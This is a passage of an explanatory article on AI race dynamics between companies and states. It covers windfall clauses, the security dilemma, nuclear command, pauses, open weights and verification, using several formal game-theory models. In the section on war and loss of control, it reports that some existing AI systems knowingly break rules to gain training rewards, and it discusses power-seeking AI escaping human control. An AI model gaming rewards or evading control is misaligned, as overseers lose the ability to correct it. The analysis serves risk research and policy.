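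Prices somewhat support that reading. Graylin reports that Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year of 2026 came within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. The November Arena ranking lists Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and Claude Fable 5, in sixth place, at $10. Anthropic charges $8 for Claude Fable 5.2, a fifth less than for version 5.1. Meta's Muse Ember, a model for simple repetitive tasks, costs $0.10. Prices like these would be hard to explain if the leading company had a captive market. They don't rule out a large prize, though, because the costs of running AI may be falling too and the market may be growing.

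### Could a short lead become a long one?

All these figures come from before AI had taken over most AI research. Suppose a company three months ahead uses its AI to double the speed of its research, while its rivals continue at the old pace. In the next six months it makes a year's progress and they make half a year's, so its lead grows from three months to nine.

A lead of the same length can matter more late in a race. In Gan's racing scenario, the companies take about 15 months to get halfway from automated engineering to AI that surpasses every human scientist, and about three months to go the rest of the way. A company three months behind would therefore be only halfway when the leader finished. But Gan's formula gives the leader less than a 40 percent chance of the prize against two rivals that are each three months behind, because it is based on months of lead and not on how far apart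 the companies' systems are. If AI accelerates its own development in this way, Gan's model may understate the value of a short lead near the end.

If rivals can always copy what the leader had four months ago, the lead can't grow beyond four months, however quickly the leader moves. Graylin thinks it is almost impossible to keep software and know-how secret. AI companies train their models on the outputs of rivals' models, and Chinese companies usually publish detailed papers with each major release. But a leader could keep its best system for its own research. Rivals then couldn't train on the system's outputs, and Epoch's index wouldn't show the lead, because it includes only models with enough public test results.

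A shortage of computing power could also hold the leader back, since faster researchers still need chips to run their experiments. In Gan's model, quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles the pace. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a blog post written before GPT-5 came out, cites the shortage as a reason to doubt that AI will suddenly improve itself without limit.

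The post argues that a short lead would give a decisive advantage only if AI improved itself in that way. Thomas Edison became rich from electricity, but his lead did not make the United States dominant, and every developed country now has electricity. A country two years behind in an ordinary technology has a somewhat worse version of it, whereas a country six months behind in self-improving AI might have nothing that could compete. But the same self-improvement would leave the leader no time to correct one version of its AI before a far more powerful one replaced it. The leader would probably lose control, which makes it less likely that it could use its lead.

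Graylin also rejects the idea of a decisive advantage, but his reason is that AI has no finish line. He expects any advantage in software to disappear within weeks or months unless its holder is willing to use it in an all-out attack, which would bring devastating retaliation. He adds that the loudest believers in a decisive advantage are AI companies and their investors, who benefit from lighter regulation and more government funding.

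But competitors act on what they expect, so a widespread belief in a decisive advantage could speed up the race even if Graylin is right.

### Promising to give away part of the prize

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause in 2020 to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. Under the clause, AI companies promise in advance to donate a large share of any extremely large profits. Bova and colleagues added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model and found that it could also make the race safer, because the companies compete for a smaller prize.

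In the Armstrong model, the leader's safety level is its capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the winner gives away a share τ of the prize, enmity effectively shrinks from e to

e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τw),

where w measures how the companies feel about the donations. At w = 0 they value the donated money as much as their own winnings, and at w = 1 they think it is no better than a disaster. With a gap of 0.3 and e at 1, the risk of disaster without a clause is 70 percent. If the companies pledge half the prize and w is 0.4, effective enmity falls to 0.625 and the risk to 52 percent. A pledge of about 80 percent would remove the risk completely. At w = 1 the clause makes no difference, so the companies need to choose causes that they all care about.

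Even the leader can gain by signing. With half the prize pledged, its expected payoff in this example rises from 0.30 to 0.38, because the lower risk outweighs the money it gives up. The laggard's payoff rises from 0 to 0.14. But a leader with a gap of 0.9 would already be 90 percent safe, and the clause would lower its payoff from 0.9 to 0.8. This fits Bova and colleagues' finding that companies have most reason to join when the race is most dangerous.

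In Gan's model, a promise to give away two thirds of the winner's extra prize would reduce the winner's share from 67 to 50 percent, which would lower the risk from 75 to 49 percent. The companies would still ignore most of the hazard they create for each other.

Each company would like the others to sign while it stays out, because even a company that doesn't sign benefits from a safer race. Bova and colleagues therefore suggest a contract that takes effect only if every competitor signs. Making the winner pay is harder. A company with extreme profits might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts, and one with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to pay. The promise therefore becomes less credible as the prize shifts from money to power over everyone else.

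### Publishing research findings

Companies could also weaken the contest by sharing their discoveries instead of their profits. Gan considers an ideal case in which every company publishes its findings about making AI more capable as soon as it has them. The companies then work from the same knowledge and reach each new level together, so none can get ahead by working faster. Each company's research also brings the danger and the benefits forward for everyone in the same proportion, so a company weighing one against the other reaches the same answer as the whole industry would. Research falls to 0.06 percent of computing power, the same share as under the common rule.

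Real publication would fall short of this. If companies publish after a delay, each discovery still gives its owner a head start until it is published. They could also keep their most valuable work private, which would give them a reason to speed up again.

A more basic objection is that publication spreads dangerous capabilities. Gan's model covers accidents and loss of control but not deliberate misuse. Findings that help three companies build more capable systems could also help criminals and terrorists. Graylin considers such misuse a bigger and more certain threat than a decisive advantage, because terrorists, unlike states, do not fear retaliation. He still wants American companies to release more open models, so that other countries build on American technology.

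Gan's calculation leaves out foreign rivals, who would also see the published findings. A foreign company that used them while keeping its own discoveries secret could get ahead of everyone who published, and the contest would start again between countries. Gan points out that sharing findings only among domestic companies would require a way to keep foreigners out, which would be difficult if the findings were as hard to protect as Graylin believes.

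Companies could avoid much of this danger by publishing only their safety findings, but they would still compete. In Gan's model, if shared findings made safety research 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent, provided companies kept using 50 percent of their computing power for capability research. They would instead raise that share to 61 percent, which would bring the risk back up to 66 percent.

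## Does military value make a race more dangerous?

Companies can make a race less intense by sharing the prize, but a state can't easily share a military advantage with the rival it wants to deter. Military value makes losing the race worse. It also changes who decides how much risk is acceptable, because governments can keep military projects secret and overrule the officials who regulate safety.

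### The security dilemma

Suppose a state builds missile defences only to protect its cities. Its rival can't be sure that is the only purpose, and a state that no longer fears retaliation might be more willing to attack. The rival therefore builds weapons that can get past the defences, and the first state ends up no safer than before. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences can't stop, seems to be an example. The political scientist James Fearon, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection published with RAND, writes that worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to its development.

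Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma. As Robert Jervis described it in 1978, the steps a state takes to protect itself often make other states less secure. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* points out that making a rival less secure is not always harmful, because it may deter an attack. The harm comes from the rival's response. Both sides may spend heavily and end up with the same balance of power, or they may introduce a weapon that leaves both worse off. In the First World War, Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French progress with poison gas. Chemical weapons increased suffering on both sides and gave neither a significant military advantage.

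Scharre thinks AI could speed up warfare in a similar way. If one side lets machines make battlefield decisions faster than people can, the other may have to do the same to keep up, even if the machines make bad decisions. Both sides would then have less control over how a war spreads and ends.

### Fewer checks on safety

Fear of a rival can persuade a government to remove its own safety rules. Lawfare quotes US Vice President JD Vance's concern that pausing AI development for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country becomes more secure by dismantling safety oversight to dominate AI. He argues that the security risks of AI call for stronger regulation instead.

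Secrecy also weakens outside scrutiny. Outside experts can't find faults in a system they don't know about, and rivals can't easily inspect it either. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to increase secrecy and so make public debate about the risks harder.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper on technology races between states, gives an older example. President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. He knew this made an unintended nuclear war more likely, but he wanted to be able to stop an invasion quickly. He also kept the decision secret, so the public had no chance to object.

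### When a state deploys before it understands the risks

Stafford and colleagues model two states that compete for a decisive strategic advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which can rise over time. In each period it can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. Greater power improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states equally. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without any risk.

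Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −e, where e is enmity. Because e is between 0 and 1, losing is always better than a disaster, but only slightly better when e is high.

A simplified version of the laggard's choice shows why enmity matters. Suppose the leader will win safely unless the laggard acts now. If the laggard deploys its crude version of the technology, it has a 20 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. Otherwise nothing happens and the leader wins. Holding back is worth −e to the laggard, while deploying is worth −0.1 − 0.7e:

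| Enmity (e) | Value of holding back | Value of deploying | Laggard's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.275 | Hold back |
| 0.6 | −0.60 | −0.52 | Deploy |

The laggard holds back until e passes one third. If its chance of winning were only 2 percent, it would hold back until e reached 0.83. A laggard is therefore most dangerous when it is hostile and still has a reasonable chance of winning.

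In the full model, a laggard that waits may also catch up. It would then understand the technology better and could deploy an equally powerful version with less risk. When enmity is high and the laggard is capable, it deploys while it is behind, so catching up lowers the risk. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, it deploys only after catching up, so catching up raises the risk. If enmity is low enough, both states wait until one has mastered the technology, and there is no risk.

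A hostile laggard can also make the leader less careful. The leader may deploy a riskier version to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

In the Armstrong model, by contrast, teams that know they are evenly matched are the most reckless, because the smallest difference in score decides the race. The outcome in the Stafford model depends partly on chance, so two evenly matched states can each hope to be the first to master a safe version.

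The United States and China are hard to place in this model. China's lag of about seven months could make it a capable laggard, but a lag in months doesn't translate directly into a chance of winning. Nobody has measured the two countries' enmity on the model's scale either. The model also leaves out leaders who would rather risk a disaster than lose. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found falling behind unacceptable.

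### Can safer technology make a race more dangerous?

Making a technology safer can encourage states to deploy it sooner, an effect known as risk compensation. The table below shows how large this effect can be in Stafford and colleagues' model. It uses the settings from their main examples, with one state at level 2 and the other at level 1, and gives the risk in the safest outcome the two states can sustain.

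| Risk of disaster each time a state deploys its most powerful version | Overall risk if e is 0.3 | Overall risk if e is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 4% | 24% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |

When e is 0.3, a 22 percent risk is enough to deter both states from deploying their most powerful versions before they have mastered the technology. They deploy weaker versions, and only if the laggard catches up. If safety research lowers the risk to 16 percent, both states deploy their most powerful versions immediately, and the overall risk roughly quadruples. Further research then makes the race safer, but even at 10 percent it is more dangerous than at 22 percent. When e is 0.6, both states already deploy their most powerful versions at 22 percent, so each reduction in that risk makes the race safer.

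Greater enmity never lowers the risk in this model, but safety research can increase the risk. Stafford and colleagues think this could happen with fully autonomous weapons. Major military powers have held back from using them for fear of terrible mistakes, and a partial improvement in safety might convince governments that the weapons are safe enough while substantial risks remain. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share their results until they can greatly reduce the risk, or work on making a less powerful version of a technology safer so that states choose it instead.

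### Rushed testing without an arms race

Scharre did not consider military AI an arms race, but he argued that the perception of one could lead militaries to cut testing. AI based on machine learning can fail in unfamiliar ways, so militaries need new methods to test it. In 2017 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US Defense Department, reported that deep neural networks were immature in reliability and that ordinary methods of checking software might not work on them.

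The Pentagon has since put more pressure on testing time by directing the military to integrate commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. According to Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the reasoning is that new ideas in AI spread so quickly that each week a model spends in testing or integration gives adversaries time to put the same capability to use. He also mentions a "barrier removal board" meant to speed up adoption. The 30-day target leaves little time to design new tests for an unfamiliar model, though it doesn't show that anyone has skipped a test.

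Military users also have good reasons to want reliable systems. A weapon that fails in battle endangers the side using it. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* notes that military equipment often has to withstand harsher conditions than commercial products, even if this makes it heavier or harder to use. Scharre thinks that without competition, militaries might field AI more or less safely, though with some accidents.

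Militaries regard some accidents as a normal part of training and adopting new equipment. From 2006 to 2020, more than 5,000 US service members died in accidents unrelated to war. Militaries have accepted far more accidents in wartime. According to a source cited by Stafford and colleagues, more than 15,000 people died in aviation accidents on American soil during the Second World War, as the US military rapidly adopted new aircraft. The number of people learning to fly also rose sharply, so haste does not explain all of those deaths.

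The demand for reliability also does little to reduce the wider dangers of military AI. A system that speeds up attacks may work exactly as its users want and still leave leaders less time to stop a war.

### Would losing the race threaten a state's survival?

Enmity depends on what a state expects to happen if it loses the race. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, examines the premise that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), meaning that either the Communist Party would no longer rule or China would no longer be a great power. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the possibility that superintelligence would produce a "wonder weapon" able to overcome cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems.

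Fearon's chapter in the Perry World House collection argues that nuclear weapons would still protect a state that lost the race. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half the population of South Korea, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares great-power war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state fighting for its survival can outbid a stronger one.

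A state with advanced AI could escape this danger only by destroying its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, or by stopping almost every weapon the rival launched. Destroying them would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles, then hitting them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an attack that nobody could rehearse. The rival could make this harder by using decoys and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks.

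A perfect defence would be even harder. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state could smuggle nuclear weapons into its rival's cities instead of firing them. Fearon doubts that anything short of near-universal mind control could guarantee success against a determined opponent.

If he is right, a nuclear-armed state has less to fear from losing, so its enmity should be lower. In the simplified example above, reducing e from 0.6 to 0.25 is enough to make the laggard hold back. States without nuclear weapons would not have this protection. China's nuclear weapons could deter an invasion, but they might not keep China a great power if its economy fell far behind.

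Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed. The threatened state would then build more weapons or change how it controls them, which could be dangerous and expensive. He also thinks AI could help a state seize territory in some cases, such as a Chinese attack on Taiwan. But he worries more about individuals and small groups using AI to make biological or chemical weapons.

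Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. They also object that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence because nobody can yet say what it would be like, though a threat that is hard to imagine can still be likely.

### War and loss of control

Fearon takes no position on whether AI systems could themselves threaten international security. Rendall and his co-authors think that possibility makes a race to superintelligence different from earlier arms races. A state can hope to win the race and so avoid being overtaken, but if the winner can't control its own AI, it loses along with everyone else. Racing also cuts into safety research and makes rivals less willing to work together on learning how to control AI.

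Rendall and colleagues base their concern about losing control of a superintelligent system partly on existing systems, some of which knowingly break rules to obtain the rewards used in their training. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Neither finding shows that people would lose control, but Rendall and colleagues argue that the possible harm is too great to ignore.

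An AI race could also lead to war in new ways. States can't measure each other's AI capability as easily as they can count missiles, so both sides in a crisis might expect to win. A state might also attack its rival's data centres to stop it from gaining a decisive lead. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that such an attack would happen, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. But they think an attack would become more likely if one country's AI were clearly improving itself very fast.

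Karl Mueller, writing in the Perry World House collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about how close a rival is to such AI matter more than the rival's actual progress. He adds that China might be content to let the United States go first and then copy its work. Nuclear deterrence could therefore reduce both the fear of conquest and the risk of war over AI, but it would do nothing to keep AI under human control.

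### Could a secure lead leave room for caution?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build a large lead in AI because it could later give up part of that lead to work on safety. The formal models offer some support for this argument. In the Armstrong model, a leader with a larger lead can take more precautions and still win. Stafford and colleagues find that the risk is often lowest when the laggard is too far behind to have much chance of winning.

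Before reaching that point, however, the leader may have to pass through the stage when a hostile laggard is most likely to gamble. Rendall and colleagues also point out that China would have to let the American lead grow without starting a war, and the United States would have to want to use its lead for safety. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator at home. The lead would also have to last long enough to be useful, and in recent years the leader in AI has been only months ahead.

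### Human control of nuclear weapons

Even hostile states have some interest in each other's safety. In the Perry World House collection, Miles Brundage observes that neither the United States nor China benefits if the other completely loses control of its AI systems.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting included the same point.

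The statement doesn't define human control or explain how either country could check that the other maintains it. A president could make the final decision but rely on AI to detect an attack and recommend a response. With only minutes to decide, the president might simply approve the recommendation. Stafford and colleagues noted in 2022 that the United States, Russia and China all seemed to be moving towards more automation, including systems that suggest options for nuclear retaliation.

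Several countries have since given assurances that people will stay involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit. They think automating the decision to launch might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system provides a precedent.

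## Does it matter whether the harm can be undone?

Nobody can take back a nuclear launch, so even hostile states have a reason to keep people in charge of the decision to launch. Most steps in a technology race are easier to reverse. A company can switch off a faulty product, and a state can restart a paused programme. Developers take a risk more readily when they can undo the result, but the effect on a race depends on what they can undo.

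### Four things that may be irreversible

The harm itself may be permanent, as a death is, or repairable, as when a company repays stolen money. Permanent harm makes an accident worse, so it gives developers a reason to be careful if they would suffer it themselves.

The release of a technology may be permanent even if it hasn't caused any harm yet. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can cut off access as soon as it finds a fault, but not once other people have copies. Being able to withdraw a technology makes early deployment less risky, so developers tend to deploy sooner.

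The loss of a lead may also be permanent. A developer that pauses loses a few months of sales if it can catch up afterward, but it could lose the whole prize if a rival is by then too far ahead to catch. AI companies have so far regained lost leads within months, though that could change if AI begins to speed up its own development.

Finally, a decision to stop may be permanent. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops can never start again, while their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms resume at any time. A firm risks less by pausing if it can resume, but its rival's pause is also less reassuring because the rival can resume too. But as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat that a rival will resume racing can keep both firms paused. Fudenberg and Koh note that such threats could also keep a race going beyond the point where firms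 would otherwise stop.

### When permanent harm deters a race

Suppose two companies have developed the same technology, which is safe with probability 0.8. A company that deploys it alone gains 10, and two that deploy together gain 5 each. If both wait, they learn whether the technology is safe and deploy it only if it is, but the delay reduces their gains by 10 percent. A company that waits while its rival deploys gains nothing. If the technology is dangerous and either company deploys it early, both suffer the harm.

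The table compares a permanent harm that costs each company 100 with a repairable one that costs each company 5.

| | Harm costs 100 | Harm costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 3.6 each | 3.6 each |
| Deploying alone | −12 | 7 |
| Both deploy | −16 each | 3 each |
| Waiting while the rival deploys | −20 | −1 |

When both companies wait, for example, each expects 0.8 × 5 × 0.9 = 3.6. A company that deploys alone expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 if the harm is permanent.

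With the repairable harm, each company does better by deploying, whether or not its rival deploys. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but a mild one, since both companies end up with 3 instead of the 3.6 they would get if both waited. With the permanent harm, the companies are in an assurance game. Each does better by waiting if its rival waits (3.6 instead of −12) and by deploying if its rival deploys (−16 instead of −20). In this example, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when the harm reaches 22.

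Once the rival has deployed, the size of the harm no longer affects the company's choice, because the company is exposed to the danger either way and gains a share of the market worth 4 by deploying too. If the harm were 1,000, deploying would be worth −196 and waiting −200, still a difference of 4. Irreversible harm that falls on both sides therefore deters only a company that expects its rival to hold back.

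But a greater harm does reduce how confident the company has to be that its rival will wait. With a harm of 100, waiting is better if the probability that the rival waits is above about 20 percent. With a harm of 1,000, the threshold is about 2 percent. Being able to recover a lost lead also lowers the threshold. If the company could respond to its rival's deployment so quickly that it lost only 1 point by waiting instead of 4, the 20 percent threshold would fall to 6 percent.

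These results assume that both companies' technologies have the same fault. If each instead had an independent 20 percent chance of failing, a second deployment would raise the chance of harm from 20 to 36 percent. With a harm of 100, the second company would add an expected loss of 16 for a gain of less than 5, so it would do better to wait even after its rival had deployed. But AI systems may well share faults. Choi and colleagues point out that developers now adapt most leading language systems from a small number of underlying models, so nearly all of them could inherit the same defects.

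### What a pause can and can't stop

Step hazard is the risk that comes with each advance in a technology, such as training a more powerful AI whose behaviour nobody knows yet. State hazard is the risk of having a capability in use, and it lasts as long as the capability does. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) takes the distinction from a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It gives asteroid strikes as an example of a state hazard, because a strike becomes more likely the longer humanity remains unprotected. Creating the first superintelligence is a step hazard, because the risk comes from a single event and doesn't grow with time.

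Gan combines the two in one formula:

hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of progress × speed of progress) × e^(−S),

where S is the amount of safety knowledge. When developers pause, the speed of progress falls to zero and the step hazard disappears. The state hazard remains, although it shrinks as safety research adds to S.

Suppose the state hazard is 2 percent a month when a pause begins. At the rate of learning that Gan assumes, safety research reduces it by about 8 percent each month. Over a 12-month pause, the chance of a disaster is still 14 percent. In return, everything that comes after the pause is safer. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much danger lies ahead:

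| Chance of disaster in the rest of development, without a pause | Total chance with a 12-month pause |
|---|---|
| 60% | 38% |
| 21% | 21% |
| 10% | 17% |

The break-even point of 21 percent is the same for a pause of any length if development afterwards continues at its old pace, but it might speed up. In Gan's model, companies keep adding computing power during a pause in training, so after a one-year pause, a company that puts the same share of that power into research as before makes progress twice as fast.

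In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, too, the danger continues while a leader pauses to let safety research catch up. If safety advances at half the speed of an all-out race, a leader that has raced six months too far has to wait a year before the danger ends.

State hazard is the basis of a common argument against slowing down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that if a risky technology already exists, stopping further development isn't safe. Development can produce solutions, and a richer society is willing to spend more on safety. The 2024 version of the paper also argues that faster development shortens the time spent at each level of technology. Their argument is about speeding up technology as a whole, though. It gives much less support to a race to make AI more capable, which could leave safety research behind.

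A lasting danger can also weaken a firm's own reasons to stop, because it lowers the value of the future profits the firm would put at risk by continuing. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. Suppose a firm discounts future profits by 5 percent a year, and an advance would raise its profits by 10 percent but add one percentage point a year to a permanent risk of disaster. If the existing risk is 1 percent a year, the advance lowers the firm's value from 16.7 to 15.7 times its current annual profit, so the firm stops. If the existing risk is already 20 percent a year, the advance raises the firm's value from 4.0 to 4.2 times that profit, so the firm goes ahead.

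To remove state hazard completely, developers would have to stop building new systems and also withdraw those already in use, which they can do only if the release was reversible.

### Learning from a rival's mistakes

If developers can withdraw a technology, deploying it early can show whether it is safe. In the model of Choi and colleagues, two firms each decide whether to deploy at once or spend a period testing first. Tests miss some dangers, but deployment always reveals whether the technology is safe. A firm that discovers a danger withdraws its product, so the harm lasts only one period. If the other firm waited, it sees what happened and, if both technologies have the same fault, learns about its own without deploying it.

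Competition can distort the firms' decisions in either direction. The table applies the model's formulas to a technology with a 20 percent chance of being unsafe. A safe technology earns 1 per period, which the firms share if both deploy, and an unsafe one costs 5 in liability. If one firm's technology is unsafe, the other's has the same fault.

| | Tests catch 95% of dangers, first firm keeps 80% of the market | Tests catch 85% of dangers, first firm keeps 55% of the market |
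|---|---|---|
| Both deploy at once | 0.30 each | 0.30 each |
| Deploying alone | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Waiting while the rival deploys | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Both test first | 0.35 each | 0.26 each |

When tests are good and the first firm keeps most of the market, both firms deploy immediately, although each would earn more if both tested first. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. When tests are weaker and being first matters little, both firms wait because each would rather let the other discover the danger, even though each would earn more if both deployed.

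Choi and colleagues find that the likely mistake also depends on the level of risk. When the risk is moderate, firms may deploy too early. When it is higher, they may wait too long, and when it is very high, neither firm deploys early, whether or not they compete. Fear of missing out makes early deployment more common. In some cases the firms could both test or both deploy, and each deploys only because it expects the other to.

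Firms that wait "too long" in this sense are only earning less profit than they could. The public may prefer them to wait, because firms are liable for only part of the harm. Choi and colleagues find that when the harm to society is very large, society is better off if neither firm deploys early, unless people value later benefits much more than early ones.

These results depend heavily on whether the firm can withdraw the product. A single firm with the same technology and tests that catch 75 percent of dangers expects a payoff of 0.60 from deploying at once and 0.55 from testing first, so it deploys. If it couldn't withdraw an unsafe product, the harm would continue into the second period and deploying at once would be worth −0.40, so the firm would test first. An irreversible release should therefore make a firm more cautious, as long as the firm has to pay for the harm.

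The waiting firm also has to survive its rival's mistake. In this model, the firm that deploys pays the liability and its rival is unharmed. In the earlier example, the harm fell on both companies, so the one that waited learned about the danger only by being harmed itself.

### Which AI harms allow this kind of learning?

Factual errors and biased answers are the easiest AI failures to learn from. Users notice many of them soon after release, each usually does limited damage, and the developer can correct the model or take it offline. Rivals can check their own systems for the same fault, much as spacecraft designers could study an accident before the next flight.

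Learning is harder when many organisations depend on the same model. Choi and colleagues warn that a fault in a widely used system could disrupt finance and healthcare at the same time. The fault would be obvious, but hospitals and banks that had built their work around the model couldn't easily stop using it. Switching becomes harder as an AI system adapts to its users, so a release that was easy to reverse in its first month may be hard to reverse a few years later.

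Some dangers also take time to appear. Choi and colleagues assume that an unsafe technology always causes harm in its first period, so a first period without harm proves that a technology is safe. Suppose instead that a system has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, and that an unsafe system has only a 30 percent chance of causing noticeable harm in its first year. A year without trouble would then lower the chance that the system is unsafe only to 15 percent, which is far from proof of safety.

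People can't rely on trial and error to deal with a loss of control over AI. In the model, people can learn from a failure only if they can withdraw the system, and they can't withdraw a system they have lost control of. A small failure could still serve as a warning if it happened in a system people could shut down, but the warning would help only if weaker systems fail in the same ways as the more powerful ones that follow.

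### Published model weights

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine how it behaves, is the clearest example of a release that can't be recalled. The developer can take down the download page, but anyone who already has the weights can keep using the model and retrain it for other purposes. If the developer later finds a dangerous fault, it can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to install it, and someone who wants to misuse the model will keep the old one.

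People can stop using a published model if it merely gives poor answers, so not every harm from publishing weights is permanent. Being unable to withdraw the weights matters most when a few users could do great damage, for example by using the model to help make a biological weapon. The published model then creates a state hazard that its developer can't end, and that would remain even if all developers agreed to stop training new models. Better defences could still reduce the danger.

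Open weights can also make a race less intense. Choi and colleagues recommend public support for open-weight AI because cheap alternatives reduce the advantage of being first. In the example above, with tests that catch 95 percent of dangers, reducing the first firm's market share from 80 to 55 percent is enough to make both firms test before they deploy. But their model assumes that firms can withdraw an unsafe technology, and a developer gives up that ability by publishing the weights. The recommendation is therefore safer for models whose worst failures people can repair.

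A developer could keep more of its options open by first offering a model only through its own computers, correcting the faults that users find, and publishing the weights later. Competition makes this harder. If a rival publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, waiting no longer keeps that capability from people who would misuse it, and the developer still loses customers. The developer is then in the same position as the company in the first example whose rival has already deployed.

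## Does it matter whether rivals can check on each other?

If a developer is willing to hold back as long as its rival does too, it needs to know what the rival is doing. A promise is weak evidence, because a rival that plans to race also has reason to promise restraint.

An imperfect check can be enough to make a developer hold back. In the assurance game described earlier, a developer should be careful if its rival is more than 50 percent likely to be careful. Suppose it puts that probability at 40 percent, so it plans to race. It first sends an inspector who never accuses a careful rival but catches only 60 percent of rivals that race. If the inspector finds nothing, the probability that the rival is careful rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4), or about 63 percent, and the developer holds back. An inspector who catches more than a third of racing rivals would be enough to change its decision.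 In a prisoner's dilemma, the developer would still race after the same clean report unless there were a penalty for racing.

### When firms can see each other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The danger comes from advancing, so it ends once both have stopped. They first assume that each firm sees immediately when the other stops.

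Advancing for another year raises all of a firm's future profits by some percentage, but the firm might also lose them all. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms stop advancing no later than the point where the percentage gain, calculated as if the rival stood still, equals the chance of losing them.

Suppose that after t years, further progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.30/(1 + t) a year, and the hazard is always 5 percent a year. After two years the gain is 10 percent a year, twice the hazard, so the firms continue. After five years the gain has fallen to 5 percent, equal to the hazard, and they stop. By then they have run a cumulative 22 percent risk of disaster.

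Neither firm goes past year five because each can see what the other is doing. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will notice, and that the rival would risk more than it would gain by continuing alone.

But being able to check on each other doesn't make the firms stop as early as they would both like. Suppose each firm's progress also lowers the other's profits at a rate of 0.20/(1 + t) a year. When both advance, profits grow at only 0.10/(1 + t), which falls to the hazard rate after one year. Both firms would be better off stopping then, when the total risk is only 5 percent, but each gains by continuing until year five, whatever the other does. To stop sooner, they would need an agreement that punishes whoever breaks it.

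### When news of a stop travels slowly

Suppose a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. Until then, the firm that stopped falls behind and is still exposed to any disaster the other causes. If the delay is long enough, two firms that expect each other to race have no reason to stop, and they keep racing until disaster strikes.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 25 percent, and the hazard is 1 a year (a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year). If the firms discount future profits by 10 percent a year, endless racing is sustainable only when the average delay is longer than 15 years. At a hazard of 0.6 a year, the minimum would be seven years. The minimum is longer for a more dangerous technology because continuing to race is worth less.

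When detection is fast enough, the firms always stop eventually, but each would prefer the other to stop first, so they go somewhat past the point where they would have stopped with perfect observation. Fudenberg and Koh show that this overshoot approaches zero as the detection delay approaches zero.

### Three levels of trust

So far, each firm knows that its rival is rational and will stop when that is in its interest. Fudenberg and Koh next let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop. Trust here means the probability that the rival is rational.

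If trust is low, neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If trust is intermediate, two rational firms may both stop at once or both race forever, depending on what they expect of each other. If trust is high, the probability that two rational firms race forever falls quickly as trust grows.

Faster detection can at first make restraint harder. The table uses the same example, with a hazard of 1 a year and trust of only 8 percent:

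| Average delay in learning that a rival has stopped | What two rational firms do |
|---|---|
| More than 28 months | Both stop at once, or neither ever stops |
| 7 to 28 months | Neither ever stops |
| Less than 7 months | Endless racing is possible but no longer certain |

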